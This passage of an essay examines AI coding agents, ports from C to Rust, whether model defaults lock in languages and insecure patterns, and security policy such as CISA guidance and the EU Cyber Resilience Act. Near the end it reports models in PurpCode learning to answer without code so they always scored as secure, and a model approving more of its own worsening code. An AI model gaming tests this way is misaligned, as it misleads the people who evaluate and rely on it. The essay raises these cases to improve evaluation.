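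In February Kling called porting a sidetrack and said the team would go on developing the browser in C++. But by Ladybird's July newsletter, the developers had moved much of the browser's styling and layout code to Rust, and in August they moved CSS parsing and painting as well. According to the August newsletter, they compared the Rust and C++ parsers on the full test suite and deleted the C++ parser only when no mismatches remained. It is unclear from the newsletters how much of the later work AI did.

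Ladybird was an unusually easy case in some ways because it had excellent tests, a founder who knew the code, and no released version that other people's products relied on. The February port also left out the engine's code for ArrayBuffer, a JavaScript object that holds raw data. Almost every demonstrated exploit against Ladybird used ArrayBuffer. In July the developers hardened it by moving the contents of these objects into a reserved region of memory and forcing every access to stay inside that region.

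### TRACTOR and the larger ports

DARPA's more ambitious *TRACTOR* programme aims to translate old C automatically into Rust of the quality a skilled developer would write. DARPA announced the programme in July 2024 and started it in June 2025 with six teams. One team, Galois and its partners, combines language models with program analysis and rewrites the code in small steps, checking each one. In early 2026 Wallach, who runs the programme, reported results only on small C programs written for the purpose, and considered it too early to name a leading team.

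Language models improved so much in the meantime that Wallach asked in the same talk whether anyone still needed TRACTOR. He answered that translating code is hard, but producing evidence that the translation is equivalent is harder. He is surely right, because a team won't abandon C code that has worked for twenty years based only on a demonstration.

Curl's recent history illustrates his point. Stenberg (2026), in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, describes two AI rewrites of curl and its library that appeared within a few months of each other. One reportedly cost $8,600, which would have paid for fewer than nine lines at $1,000 a line. Stenberg, who founded curl, is impressed by the speed but doesn't think writing the code once was ever the hard part. He sees curl as the product of many years of decisions and user feedback. A rewrite needs long-term maintainers, and applications keep running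 the C code until they switch.

He also points out that the AI agents did so well because the models had trained on curl's code for years, and because curl has extensive documentation and thousands of test cases. So prevalence can work against lock-in, since a famous C program may be easier for models to translate when so much of its code is in their training data. An obscure program inside a factory or a bank has none of these advantages.

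A much larger port appeared in September. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) describes how GitHub moved the program that runs its Copilot agent to 800,000 lines of production Rust, and says a rewrite of that size would have been unaffordable before agents. GitHub sells the tool that did the work, so it has a reason to advertise the result. The port is also better evidence about the cost of large rewrites in general than about the cost of moving from C, which has particular problems with pointers and manual memory management. Expectations for C are more cautious. In *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation*, Rudra (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, is funding a three-year doctoral project to automate the translation of hundreds of thousands of lines.

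These ports lower the cost of switching, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a rewrite by hand would cost $500,000, of which $300,000 is for writing the code and $200,000 for checking and deploying it, and that memory errors cost the library's maintainers and users $50,000 a year. The rewrite would pay for itself in ten years, so most people would leave the C alone. If AI cut the cost of writing to $10,000, the period would fall to about four years. Nearly all of the remaining cost is for checking and deployment, so even free translation would hardly shorten the period further.

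Cheaper translation can turn what Liebowitz and Margolis call a second-degree case, where switching isn't worth the cost, into one that people could profitably remedy. But AI also makes C code cheaper to maintain. An agent can explain an old program to a newcomer and extend it in an afternoon, which reduces the pressure to switch languages and adds more C to translate later.

### What the Rust compiler adds

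In an early article about TRACTOR, Dark Reading quoted a specialist who found that many models were still weak at Rust because they had less of it to learn from. If that were the whole story, agents would have a lasting reason to prefer C. But Rust's compiler is far stricter than C's, and an agent can learn from its objections as it works. Take this fragment, which uses a piece of text after giving back its memory:

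```rust
let note = String::from("buy milk");
drop(note);              // gives the memory back
println!("{}", note);    // the compiler rejects this line
```

The equivalent C usually compiles and may print the right text in a test, because nothing has reused the memory yet. The Rust compiler rejects the program and reports the line, so an agent can fix the mistake without a test.

In *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, Rust language designer nikomatsakis (2026) argues that such rules keep agents on track where tests don't. In his experience, an agent's code often passes the first few tests and then fails the next one in some bizarre way. He quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman as saying that Rust which compiles is more or less correct. He also quotes David Tolnay's figure that Meta's engineers had written twice as much Rust in 2026 as in the previous nine years combined. That growth seems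 inconsistent with the idea that agents keep programmers using whatever language is most common, although Tolnay reports even faster growth for TypeScript.

The measurements support a weaker claim than Brockman's. When Wu, Anderson and Guha let agents run tests as they worked, the agents were about as accurate in Rust as in Python, though some models needed more text to get there. Test feedback therefore seems to make up for Rust's smaller corpus. However, the tasks were contest problems, which don't measure Rust's main benefit, memory safety. A C program can pass every test in a contest and still contain a buffer overflow, so a fair comparison would require attacking the finished programs in both C and Rust.

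Google has compared Rust and C++ changes in Android, though its figures come from its engineers' work and not from agents in particular. Rust changes needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25 per cent less time in review. Google withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many engineers write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, but they may use Rust for different kinds of component.

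A program that compiles can still do the wrong thing, as nikomatsakis accepts. Rust's memory-safety guarantee also depends on the unsafe code underneath it being correct. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, reports that Microsoft researchers used AI tools to find memory errors in Rust's core and standard libraries, including some that safe code alone could trigger. Maintainers can fix such an error once, in the library, and each program gets the fix when someone rebuilds it with the new version, whereas an overflow in an application's own C code has to be fixed in that application.

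### Patching and hardening C in place

AI can also find flaws in existing code, which may make C riskier to keep if maintainers can't fix the flaws as quickly as AI finds them. Attackers can use tools like those Microsoft's researchers used on Rust's libraries, and they would have far more to find in a program with a thousand times as many memory errors per line.

This doesn't automatically favour translation, because a rewrite takes more of the maintainers' time than a patch. A fix for a buffer overflow may be a single line that a maintainer can review in minutes, whereas the first Ladybird port alone came to 25,000 lines. If AI can write and test such fixes as well as find the flaws, having it repair the old C may take less work than translating it. Code that nobody extends contains a limited number of flaws, and Android's figures suggest that the number shrinks over time anyway.

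Maintainers can also make the remaining flaws harder to exploit. Ladybird's reserved memory region and Android's allocator both do this in software. Wallach describes newer Apple and ARM processors that attach a four-bit tag to each block of memory and to the pointers that refer to it. They stop the program if a write crosses from one tag to another. Four bits allow only 16 tags, so a stray pointer with a random tag would match about one time in 16. Older machines lack the feature. Wallach lists a dozen defences against memory errors, from developer training to sandboxing, and notes that the errors have persisted despite them.

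Translation has risks that patching avoids. It replaces code tested by years of daily use with code that nobody has used, and even a memory-safe version can contain new logic errors. The new code can also fail differently. Where C might read through an invalid pointer, a Rust program stops immediately if a value it requires is missing. Wallach traces a Cloudflare outage in November 2025 to such a stop. Stopping is usually better than leaking data, but not for a program that has to keep running.

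In the invented example, the rewrite with AI cost $210,000 and saved $50,000 a year. It would pay for itself in about two years if many newly discovered flaws doubled the yearly cost of memory errors, but would take more than ten if AI patched the C so well that the yearly cost dropped to $20,000. Libraries that read untrusted files, have good tests and rarely change are the most likely to be worth translating now. For a large program without tests, it would be sensible to use AI to write tests first, which would make the patches and any later translation safer.

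## Whether model defaults change what developers use

A model's default can lock in a practice only if developers keep what the model gives them and later models are trained on the resulting code. Tests of models can't establish either condition. Gu and colleagues measured how well models write different languages and inferred a feedback loop from the differences, though they concede that AI is not the sole driver of adoption. A model could write Erlang badly without causing any Erlang programmers to switch to Python.

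To find out whether model defaults change what developers use, researchers would need to follow developers over time and compare those who got an AI tool with similar developers who didn't. They would also need to know whether the developer or the model chose the language or library for each new project. No published study seems to do all of this, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### TypeScript's rise on GitHub

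The usual evidence for a feedback loop comes from *Octoverse* (2025), GitHub's annual report on activity on its platform. In August 2025, TypeScript became the most used language on GitHub for the first time, with about 42,000 more contributors than Python. The table shows growth over the year to that month, including in new repositories (the folders that hold a project's code and its history).

| Language | Growth in contributors | New repositories | Growth in new repositories |
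|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 67% | 5.4 million | 78% |
| Python | 49% | 9.3 million | 53% |
| JavaScript | 25% | 9.3 million | 15% |
| Java | 21% | 3.5 million | 9% |
| C# | 22% | 1.5 million | 11% |
| C++ | – | 1.7 million | 12% |

In GitHub's *TypeScript, Python, and the AI feedback loop changing software development* (2025), Idan Gazit, who leads the team behind GitHub's Copilot, gives two reasons for TypeScript's growth. First, he argues that a model trained on a trillion examples of TypeScript and only thousands of Haskell will be better at TypeScript, which gives developers a reason to choose it before they start coding. Second, TypeScript lets programmers declare what kind of value a variable holds, so a checker can reject code that treats a name as a number. GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built* gives more weight to the second reason,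 because many failures in AI-generated code show up as mismatches of this kind.

Only the training-data explanation supports the lock-in hypothesis, and the figures don't fit it very well. Working back from the gains gives TypeScript about 1.58 million contributors in August 2024, compared with 1.72 million for JavaScript and 1.74 million for Python. TypeScript then overtook both, although a feedback loop based only on popularity would have favoured the two leaders. It had an unusual advantage over JavaScript, however, because it extends that language and a team can adopt it one file at a time.

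TypeScript's growth didn't follow the defaults measured in models either. When Twist and colleagues let older models pick a language for five kinds of project, TypeScript didn't come first in any of the 40 combinations of model and project. GitHub mentions another cause of the growth, which is that nearly every major framework for web interfaces now sets up new projects in TypeScript. An agent that runs the framework's setup command gets the language its maintainers chose, whatever the model would have written by itself.

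GitHub's report describes the link between AI tools and language preferences as a correlation. It also notes that developers had already been moving to typed JavaScript for a decade, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. Gazit adds in an interview that developers who use AI tools are more likely to choose typed languages for new projects, but people who try new tools early may well try new languages early too.

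The bottom row of the table matters most for security because C++ is the only memory-unsafe language among the six. It accounted for about 5.5 per cent of their new repositories, a share that is falling because the six together grew much faster than C++ did. The number of new C++ projects still rose, and C grew by about 21 per cent, which GitHub attributes to demand for faster software, including the programs that run AI models. So far, the AI boom seems to have increased the amount of new memory-unsafe code while reducing its share of the total.

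### How much new code AI writes

The next edition, GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), came out on 28 October 2026 and leads with coding agents instead of programming languages. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40 per cent of September's pull requests, up from 17 per cent in March. A pull request is a proposed change that somebody can review before it becomes part of the project. GitHub counts only agents it can detect, so it treats the figure as a minimum.

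The number of undetected agent-drafted pull requests may be large. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. Given the two percentages, pull requests without a detected agent also rose, from about 90 million in March to as many as 165 million in September. Many of the extra ones probably came from undetected agents, though people may have become much more productive in those six months.

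Researchers have tried other ways of measuring AI's share:

- *Who is using AI to code?* trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions in 80 million commits (saved sets of changes) by 200,000 developers. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimates that AI wrote 30.1 per cent of Python functions by US developers by December 2024, before coding agents became common.
- Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, looked for traces such as instruction files for agents and commits that name an agent as co-author. They found them in 15 to 19 per cent of GitHub projects by October 2025.
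- Veracode puts AI's share at roughly half of all committed code in organisations that have adopted AI coding tools. That leaves out every organisation that hasn't.

These figures count different things (functions, projects and committed code), so they don't form a trend. Traces of agent use are also incomplete. Over 40 per cent of the projects in which Robbes and colleagues found signs of an agent had no commits marked as an agent's, and some developers tell their agents never to mark them.

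The worked model of the training loop uses the share of new code written at a language model's defaults, which none of these numbers measures. An agent that adds a page to a Java application didn't choose Java, but it may well have chosen how to build the page's database query. So the relevant share is probably far below 40 per cent for languages, but for query-writing habits it could be close to the agents' whole share of the code.

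Developers seem to accept most of what agents propose. Robbes and colleagues cite October 2025 merge rates of 86.6 per cent for Codex's pull requests and 63.2 per cent for Copilot's, which rises to 93.1 per cent when drafts are excluded. Codex users tend to revise the work privately before they open a pull request, which inflates Codex's rate. A merged pull request may also have changed a lot during review, so these rates don't measure how often reviewers replaced an insecure default with something better.

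Agents are also active in languages that aren't their usual default. Amplifying's *Rust Coding Agents*, a tracker still in preview, counted 149,000 agent-marked pull requests in public Rust projects in May 2026, or 22.2 per cent of all 669,000. Claude Code accounted for 56 per cent of the agent-marked requests. The real share is higher, because the tracker covers only six agents and misses those that work under the developer's own name.

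GitHub's share for all languages was 17 per cent in March and over 40 per cent in September, so Rust's 22.2 per cent in May doesn't look unusually low. But the two counts use different methods, and a fair comparison would need the same count for C and C++ projects, with new projects separated from old ones. Developers had already chosen Rust for most of these projects before an agent worked on them, so the count is better evidence that developers trust agents with Rust than that agents recommend it.

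### Choosing a tool and using it

The best-known argument against the feedback loop concerns how well models work with a tool once a person has chosen it. Willison accepts that models used to favour popular tools, and that a couple of years earlier they helped much more with Python and JavaScript than with less common languages. He expected coding agents to make this worse, but he gets excellent results even with tools he has only just written. He starts by telling the agent to run each tool's help command, which prints its instructions, and current models can take in a lot of documentation before they begin work. If this is typical, a tool's absence from the training data is no longer much of a reason to avoid it.

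Official skills make this easier, and Willison lists Remotion, Supabase, Vercel and Prisma as projects that offer them. But an agent usually loads a skill for a tool that is already part of the job. Skills also help established tools, since Claude Code already recommended Vercel as the host for all the JavaScript web projects in Ong and Vikati's tests.

None of this changes what models recommend, a question that Willison sets aside. Suppose that people start 100 projects, name the database library in 30 of them, and leave the choice to the agent in the other 70. Better documentation can make all 30 go well without changing which library the agent picks in the other 70. It removes one obstacle for people who want to switch, which matters for the fifth link in the chain, but it doesn't help people who don't know there is a choice.

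Armin Ronacher, who created the Python framework Flask, argues in *Fast and Hard Code* (2026) that agents have made the choice of language matter much less, because developers can now use a language they don't know and have the program rewritten later. He sees people shipping Rust who previously might not have chosen it. He thinks they want fast software and that the marketing of languages now influences them more.

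His examples are evidence against the simple version of lock-in, but not all of them are good for security, because developers who leave the popular default can end up with something worse. Two of them, a Git engine at Cloudflare and a coding agent from Vercel, are written in Zig, a low-level language that leaves much of the memory management to the programmer. He also mentions people writing their own network drivers and cryptography. Specialists used to discourage people from writing their own cryptography, for the good reason that mistakes in it are very hard to notice.

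Rails at Scale's *AI Coding Agents Are Removing Programming Language Barriers* (2025) is a first-hand account by a developer who worked only in Ruby for a decade, then contributed to C++, C and Rust projects within one year with help from Cursor and Claude Code. The developer also credits expert colleagues, who stepped in when both developer and agent were going wrong. AI helped most with syntax and general concepts, and less reliably with project-specific knowledge. The existing projects determined which languages the developer used, so the lower barrier led to more C and C++ as well as more Rust. GitHub similarly reports that shell scripts grew by 206 per cent in AI-generated projects, apparently because people no longer have to write the unpleasant parts themselves.

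Willison and Ronacher are very experienced and know which tools they want. Beginners are the most likely to accept a default, because someone who has never heard of parameterised queries won't ask for them. GitHub reported in 2025 that nearly 80 per cent of new developers on the platform used Copilot within their first week. Experts' stories are therefore weak evidence of how defaults affect beginners, for whom they matter most.

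### Developers before and after they adopt an agent

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) comes closest to a causal study of language choice. Quispe and Xu followed 5,346 GitHub developers for 28 months and identified the language of each of the 57 million files the developers changed. They dated each developer's adoption of Claude Code from the first commit that named Claude as co-author. They compared the 2,813 who adopted it between April and September 2025 with the 2,533 who adopted it in the following four months, using data from the later group only for the months before it adopted.

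In the month of adoption, developers used 2.5 more languages than the comparison predicted, against an earlier average of 0.9 a month. About 1.2 of the languages were new to them. The effect fell to 1.2 extra languages the next month and 0.7 the month after.

The jump is less dramatic than it looks because the average of 0.9 languages includes months in which a developer committed no code. In months with some code, the average was 2.9. The adoption month includes at least one commit by definition, and its total of about 3.4 languages is only modestly higher than in an ordinary active month. Quispe and Xu report that the result holds under stricter activity filters, so inactive months probably don't explain the whole effect.

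They also checked whether the rise came only from Claude's own output. When they excluded every commit that named Claude, the rise was still 1.7 languages in the first month. They call the remaining work "unassisted", which may be too strong because many agents leave no signature.

Quispe and Xu, who both have ties to GitHub, discuss a bigger problem, which is that developers choose when to adopt a coding tool. Someone who has decided to write an application in Rust may install Claude Code because they don't know Rust, in which case the new language caused the adoption. Quispe and Xu therefore describe their results as associations.

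Even if this result were fully causal, it wouldn't answer the main question, because the study measures how many languages people use and leaves which new ones they try for later work. Suppose ten developers who each know a different rare language all add Python and TypeScript after adopting an agent. Each developer becomes more versatile, but if most of their new code is in those two languages, the group becomes less diverse. The same caution applies to *Who is using AI to code?*, which found that AI led programmers to use more new libraries and combinations of libraries, because a library that is new to one programmer may be the usual choice among others.

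Figures for whole languages avoid this problem. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) tracks the number of new packages on PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems, where people publish libraries for Python, Rust and Ruby. It tests for changes in the trend after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and after coding agents arrived in February 2025.

| Registry | Change in yearly growth after ChatGPT | Further change after coding agents |
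|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | −28 | +20 |
| crates.io (Rust) | −22 | +122 |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | +27 | +118 |

The changes are in log points, which are close to percentage points for small changes and understate large ones. Growth in new Python packages slowed slightly more than growth in new Rust packages after ChatGPT, and recovered far less after agents arrived. If AI tools mainly reinforced the most popular languages, Python should have pulled ahead.

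This is good evidence against a general drift towards Python, though it concerns people who publish libraries rather than everyone who writes programs. Agents make publishing a package very easy, so some of the new packages may have no users. There is also no comparison group of languages unaffected by AI, and Rust was becoming more popular for other reasons, including pressure to use memory-safe languages.

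*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) uses a better design to study a different question, how GitHub Copilot affects hiring. Companies with earlier scheduled contract reviews tended to adopt Copilot earlier, and the researchers use those dates to separate the effect of the tool from the reasons for adopting it. Since the dates were fixed in advance, they shouldn't depend on whether a company was about to start a project in Rust. Someone with the same data could count the languages and libraries in each company's new projects before and after the review, and run a security scanner over those projects to test the lock-in hypothesis for insecure patterns.

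### Generated code in later training data

Generated code gets into later training corpora when a developer merges an agent's work into a public project and a company then collects that project along with millions of others. Much of the code never reaches those corpora. GitHub's 2025 report found that 81.5 per cent of contributions went to private repositories, which public corpora don't include.

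People also repair some flaws before the next company collects the code. In the same report, the average time to fix a critical vulnerability fell from 37 to 26 days, and 26 per cent fewer repositories received critical alerts. But alerts for broken access control, where a program lets people do things they shouldn't be able to, rose by 172 per cent to more than 151,000 repositories. GitHub attributes the rise to misconfigured permissions, which a new set of scans had started to find, and to AI-generated code that leaves out authorisation checks. The new scans make it hard to know how much the problem itself grew.

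The worked model left out the old code that stays in a corpus and slows every change. How much that code matters depends partly on how fast new code is added. GitHub logged 34.3 billion commits in the year to September 2026, up from 12.9 billion the year before. If public code is growing anything like this fast, the newest code will soon outweigh decades of older examples, unless companies filter out most of the new code. Old C and Java would then quickly lose influence to the habits of current agents.

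Whether those habits get better or worse over time depends partly on which code passes review. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, treat review as reweighting, in which each piece of code counts in proportion to its chance of acceptance. For a single insecure practice this becomes

```
s′ = s·p / (s·p + (1 − s)·q)
```

where *s* is the insecure share of what a model writes, *p* is the chance that reviewers accept an insecure version, *q* is the chance that they accept a secure one, and *s*′ is the insecure share of the accepted code. Suppose that *s* is 40 per cent, and that reviewers accept 45 per cent of insecure code and 90 per cent of secure code. The insecure share of accepted code is then 25 per cent. If the next model copies that share faithfully and faces the same reviewers, the share falls to 14 per cent, and then to 8.

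Only the ratio of *p* to *q* matters. The share stays at 40 per cent if a reviewer rejects nine-tenths of both secure and insecure code, or if a test checks only whether a query returns the right rows. A company can therefore filter its training data very strictly for working code without affecting this kind of flaw.

Song and colleagues ran the loop with several small code models, chiefly SantaCoder, which has 1.1 billion parameters. In each round, a model wrote a pool of programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those. Some filters used outside checks, such as whether the code compiled, while others used the model's own assessment. Every version ended up worse at programming than it started. Outside checks kept the code runnable and sometimes slowed the decline. Self-review could seem to work early on and then fail. In the clearest case, the model approved more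 and more of its own code as that code became less correct.

*Chasing Shadows* (2025) found a similar decline in a model trained for ten generations, each on code written by the one before. These results are a reasonable warning against letting a model approve its own training data, but they come from extreme conditions. Nobody trains a commercial model only on its predecessor's unedited output. Real training data also includes new human code and agent-written code that people have tested and corrected.

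The experiments also measured a decline in correctness rather than lock-in. Repeated training tends to eliminate rare options, which would help security where the insecure option is rare and harm it where the secure option is rare. With current models, that might mean even fewer queries built by joining strings, but also even fewer log entries that handle line breaks safely. A fairly cheap experiment could test this by running the same loop and counting the secure and insecure versions of each pattern in every round. It would also give a direct estimate of amplification, the *k* in the worked model.

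One proposed remedy is to keep machine-written material out of the corpus. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) uses a detector to do this for ordinary text. Detection would be difficult for code because so many agents leave no trace. Removing machine-written code might also be the wrong goal, because if models write safer database queries than people do, removing their code makes the corpus less secure. A filter for vulnerable code would be more useful than a filter for machine-written code, although current vulnerability detectors raise many false alarms.

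Companies can also generate training examples. *Chasing Shadows* started from 50,000 Python samples written by a model called StarCoder2, whose developers kept the ones that passed when run. Synthetic data weakens the connection between what is common on GitHub and what a model learns, because a company can produce as many parameterised queries as it wants. It can also reinforce an insecure practice if the model that generates the examples uses it and the tests never include an attack.

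## Policy levers for changing the defaults

Governments and companies can act on any link in the chain. So far governments have concentrated on the third link, where developers accept or reject a model's output. Their advice on it is voluntary, and the main duties of their strongest law don't apply until December 2027. The second link, the model's own default, has had much less attention, although far fewer people would have to act differently to change it.

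### Guidance on memory-safe languages

For years, the US government has asked software makers to switch to memory-safe languages without requiring it. The White House report *Back to the Building Blocks* (February 2024) argued that manufacturers could prevent entire classes of vulnerabilities by switching. It also encouraged researchers to find better ways to measure how secure a program is.

The first bad practice listed in CISA and FBI's nonbinding *Product Security Bad Practices* (2024) is starting a new product line for critical infrastructure in a language like C or C++ when a memory-safe one is readily available. Under the guidance, makers of existing products should publish a "memory safety roadmap", a plan for removing memory errors that begins with the riskiest code, such as code that faces the network or handles encryption. The deadline was 1 January 2026 in the first version and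 became "the end of 2025" in the second. Products whose support ends before 2030 don't need a roadmap.

The two agencies accept that switching takes a lot of time and money. They suggest that companies write new components in memory-safe languages, protect the old ones with hardware or compiler features, and rewrite the riskiest parts over time. Google had been doing much the same with Android since 2019, five years before the White House report. Android is therefore good evidence that the advice works when followed, but it doesn't show whether publishing the advice persuades companies to follow it.

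CISA and the NSA followed with a joint guide in June 2025. According to CISA's *Memory Safe Languages*, it identifies the main obstacles to adoption and recommends library support, better tools and training. ITPro's *Want to build more secure software* quotes a passage in which the guide acknowledges that other languages sometimes "remain practical necessities", and mentions legacy systems and third-party libraries.

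Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who ran CISA's Secure by Design initiative, resigned in April 2025, after some 300 companies had signed its pledge (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign*, 2025). Cybersecurity Dive reported that the programme's future was in doubt. But CISA's August 2026 review still asks producers to publish roadmaps for the vulnerability classes they haven't eliminated, eight months after the original deadline. Zorz points out that the review doesn't address why years of voluntary pledges have underdelivered. In November, Lord and Zabierek started their own organisation to develop the work further (DiMolfetta, *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*, 2026).

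There seems to be no public count of how many companies published a roadmap. Such a count would be the simplest test of the guidance and would take little effort.

Guidance may work better on agents than it has on people. A company can copy lines from CISA's list into a project's rules file, and a similar paragraph of requirements reduced security findings in Andročec's experiment. CISA's list also covers database queries built by joining strings and outdated cryptographic functions such as MD5 and SHA-1. This advice suits agents better than the advice on languages because they can follow it in new code without anyone rewriting the old code.

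### Government purchasing

A government can also refuse to buy software from companies that ignore its advice. Under rules that the Biden administration introduced, US agencies had to obtain a signed form from the makers of certain software before using it. On the form, the company attested that it followed secure development practices.

The Trump administration cancelled the requirement on 23 January 2026. Russell Vought, who directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget, called the old process "unproven and burdensome". *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) requires each agency to set its own policy according to its risks. Agencies may still use the form and may require a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. The administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal purchasing regulations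 (Crowell & Moring, *Software De-Simplified*, 2026).

Vought has a point about the lack of proof, since a company can sign a form without writing safer code. But he offers no evidence that separate agency requirements will do better. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the change as a move away from a "one-size fits-all" approach. A seller may now face different questions from every agency, and an agency without security specialists may ask very little.

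For memory safety, the loss is probably small. The form concerned how a company develops software in general, so a company could sign it and keep writing C++. But the government gave up a ready-made way to ask all its suppliers the same question. That could have been valuable because, as Vought notes, agencies rely heavily on commercial products. When a supplier improves one to win a federal contract, its other customers usually get the improvement too.

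CISA advises software buyers to ask which vulnerability classes a vendor has already eliminated, according to Zorz's summary. That is more useful than asking whether the vendor follows good practices. Buyers could also ask whether the vendor attacks the code its AI agents write before releasing it, or only checks that it runs.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is binding and has been in force since December 2024. It covers "products with digital elements", which range from baby monitors to computer programs. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. The main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* (July 2026).

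From that date, a company may sell a product in the EU only if the product meets the act's essential requirements, which Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) reproduces. The product must have a level of security appropriate to its risks. It must also meet further requirements where the manufacturer's risk assessment makes them applicable, such as reaching the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with a secure default configuration.

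The act has no separate standard for code written by AI. The duties concern the finished product and fall on its manufacturer, so a company can't excuse a flaw by explaining that an agent wrote the code. Three of the weaknesses from earlier tests illustrate how this might work:

- An agent installs a package with a published, exploitable flaw. This is the clearest breach, because the vulnerability is known. The manufacturer also has to exercise due diligence over third-party components, as Sorena explains, and presumably that includes components an agent picked.
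- An agent leaves out the limit on login attempts. Whether this breaks the rule on secure configuration depends on the risks of the product.
- An agent joins strings in a database query and nobody notices. The flaw isn't "known", but the manufacturer may still have failed to provide an appropriate level of security.

The act therefore gives companies a reason to check a model's defaults, and perhaps to pay more for a model with better ones. However, ordinary websites and many cloud services fall outside the act unless they are part of a product, and much of what people build with agents is websites. In its guidance, the Commission tries to clarify when the act covers remote data processing and free and open-source software.

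It is too early for evidence that the act makes software safer. The new reports could eventually provide some if the authorities publish how many exploited flaws belong to each vulnerability class. The burden on companies is easier to see. The guidance needed 67 examples to explain the rules, and companies had worried that even routine repairs would create extra paperwork. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) welcomes changes that reduce this risk.

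Those details could also affect the fifth link. The act has stricter rules for a "substantial modification" of a product than for an ordinary update. If regulators put a port from C to Rust in the stricter category, a company would have to assess the product again, which would make leaving C more expensive. Regulators could avoid this by stating clearly that a port with unchanged behaviour is a security fix.

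### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, also adopted in 2024, lets injured people claim compensation from a manufacturer. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. The 1985 directive continues to govern older products.

The revised directive counts software as a product. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. This removes a defence that a company that used AI might otherwise have raised, that it had no reason to expect the agent's mistake. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a security update that would have kept the product safe.

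The directive's main limit is that people can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use professionally. If an attacker uses SQL injection against a shop's software to wipe a customer's family photos, the customer may have a claim under the directive, but a customer whose address and order history are copied will usually have to rely on data protection law. The directive is thus strongest for products like cars and medical devices, where an error in C code can injure somebody, and weak for the flaws that current models most often put into web applications.

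The directive exempts free software developed outside any commercial activity. This protects volunteers, who could hardly accept unlimited claims for code they give away, and leaves the company that builds the code into a product liable for it. It is less clear whether somebody could sue the maker of a coding model, because the directive covers makers of defective components and a model that writes code looks more like a tool.

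### Security scores and shared tests

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes how the model performed in tests. A government or large customer could ask the company to include the rate at which the model writes insecure code when nobody mentions security. This would act directly on the second link. The tests cost very little compared with training a model, and the results would help customers compare models when they can't judge the security of generated code themselves.

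Published scores may prompt companies to improve their models. Anthropic's scores on Veracode's test rose sharply during a year when Veracode kept publishing comparisons. But Anthropic may have improved its models for other reasons, and nobody has compared companies that faced such publicity with similar ones that didn't.

A useful card would give a separate rate for each vulnerability class rather than a single average, since the October round of the same test showed how much the result depends on which classes are included. It would also give the share of *working* code that was vulnerable and the number of tasks behind each rate, because small tests are imprecise. With 80 tasks, a score of 62 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the difference between 62 and 68 could easily be due to chance. A thousand tasks would reduce the margin to 3 points.

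Companies would have an incentive to game any score that customers cared about. A company could train its model on the tasks in the test, or reward it for any output that passes the scanner used for grading. Similar gaming has happened by accident in research. The models in *PurpCode* learned to answer without code, which always counted as secure.

Some training for the test would be welcome. If a company teaches its model to parameterise every query to score better on SQL injection, its customers get safer queries. The harm comes when the model learns the test's particular tasks and nothing more general. An independent tester can check for that by keeping some tasks secret and rewriting the public ones. If a model passes 90 per cent of the public tasks but only 60 per cent of the rewritten versions, its public score is a poor guide to how it handles new tasks. The tester should also attack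 the finished programs, since insecure code is more likely to pass a scanner by accident than to withstand a real attack. This needs steady funding, because secret tasks leak over time and somebody has to write new ones.

### Development standards and collections of secure code

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary set of practices called the Secure Software Development Framework (SP 800-218). Vought's memo still refers agencies to it. In July 2024 NIST added a companion for makers of generative models, SP 800-218A, which is also voluntary and extends the practices to data collection, training and testing.

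SP 800-218A recommends, for instance, that companies check training data for signs of poisoning or tampering. This is sensible, but it mostly protects the model and its data from attackers. Old code that builds queries by joining strings was not planted by attackers, so a company could follow SP 800-218A carefully and still release a model that writes such queries by default. NIST could close much of this gap by adding a practice of measuring how often the model writes insecure code and recording what the company did about it.

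Guides for ordinary developers have started to address AI. The industry group SAFECode and the Center for Internet Security wrote one based on NIST's framework, with only general advice about AI. SAFECode's *What About the Role of AI* explains that the technology changed so much within nine months that it led to an update. The guide also underlies a new European standard on software security, so its advice may have more influence than its voluntary status suggests. The quick revision suggests that detailed instructions for AI could soon become outdated if they were written into law.

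Another option is a public collection of secure code that any company could train on. It would act on the first link, and on the fourth if maintainers kept adding to it. If 70 of every 100 examples in a corpus are insecure, adding 40 secure examples lowers the insecure share to 50 per cent (70 of 140), as does deleting 40 insecure ones (30 of 60). But unlike deleting, adding does not require finding the insecure examples first, which current detectors do badly.

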